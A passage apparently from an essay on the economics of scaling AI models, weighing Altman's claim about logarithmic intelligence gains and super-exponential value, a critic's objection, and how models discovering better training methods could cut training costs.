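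Altman answers, in a passage quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, that intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources but that its economic value is "super-exponential". In the example, the factor of five would keep rising until it passed ten, though Altman gave no estimate of how fast. Notes from the Circus objects that his claim assumes a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has established. An investor doesn't need such a scale but does need to know what customers would pay for a model that doesn't exist yet.

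The costs may change too. Ord suggests that models could become good enough to find better training methods themselves, and Pachocki thinks a burst of such discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, the cost in the last row of the table would fall from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, leaving a profit of more than $5 trillion.
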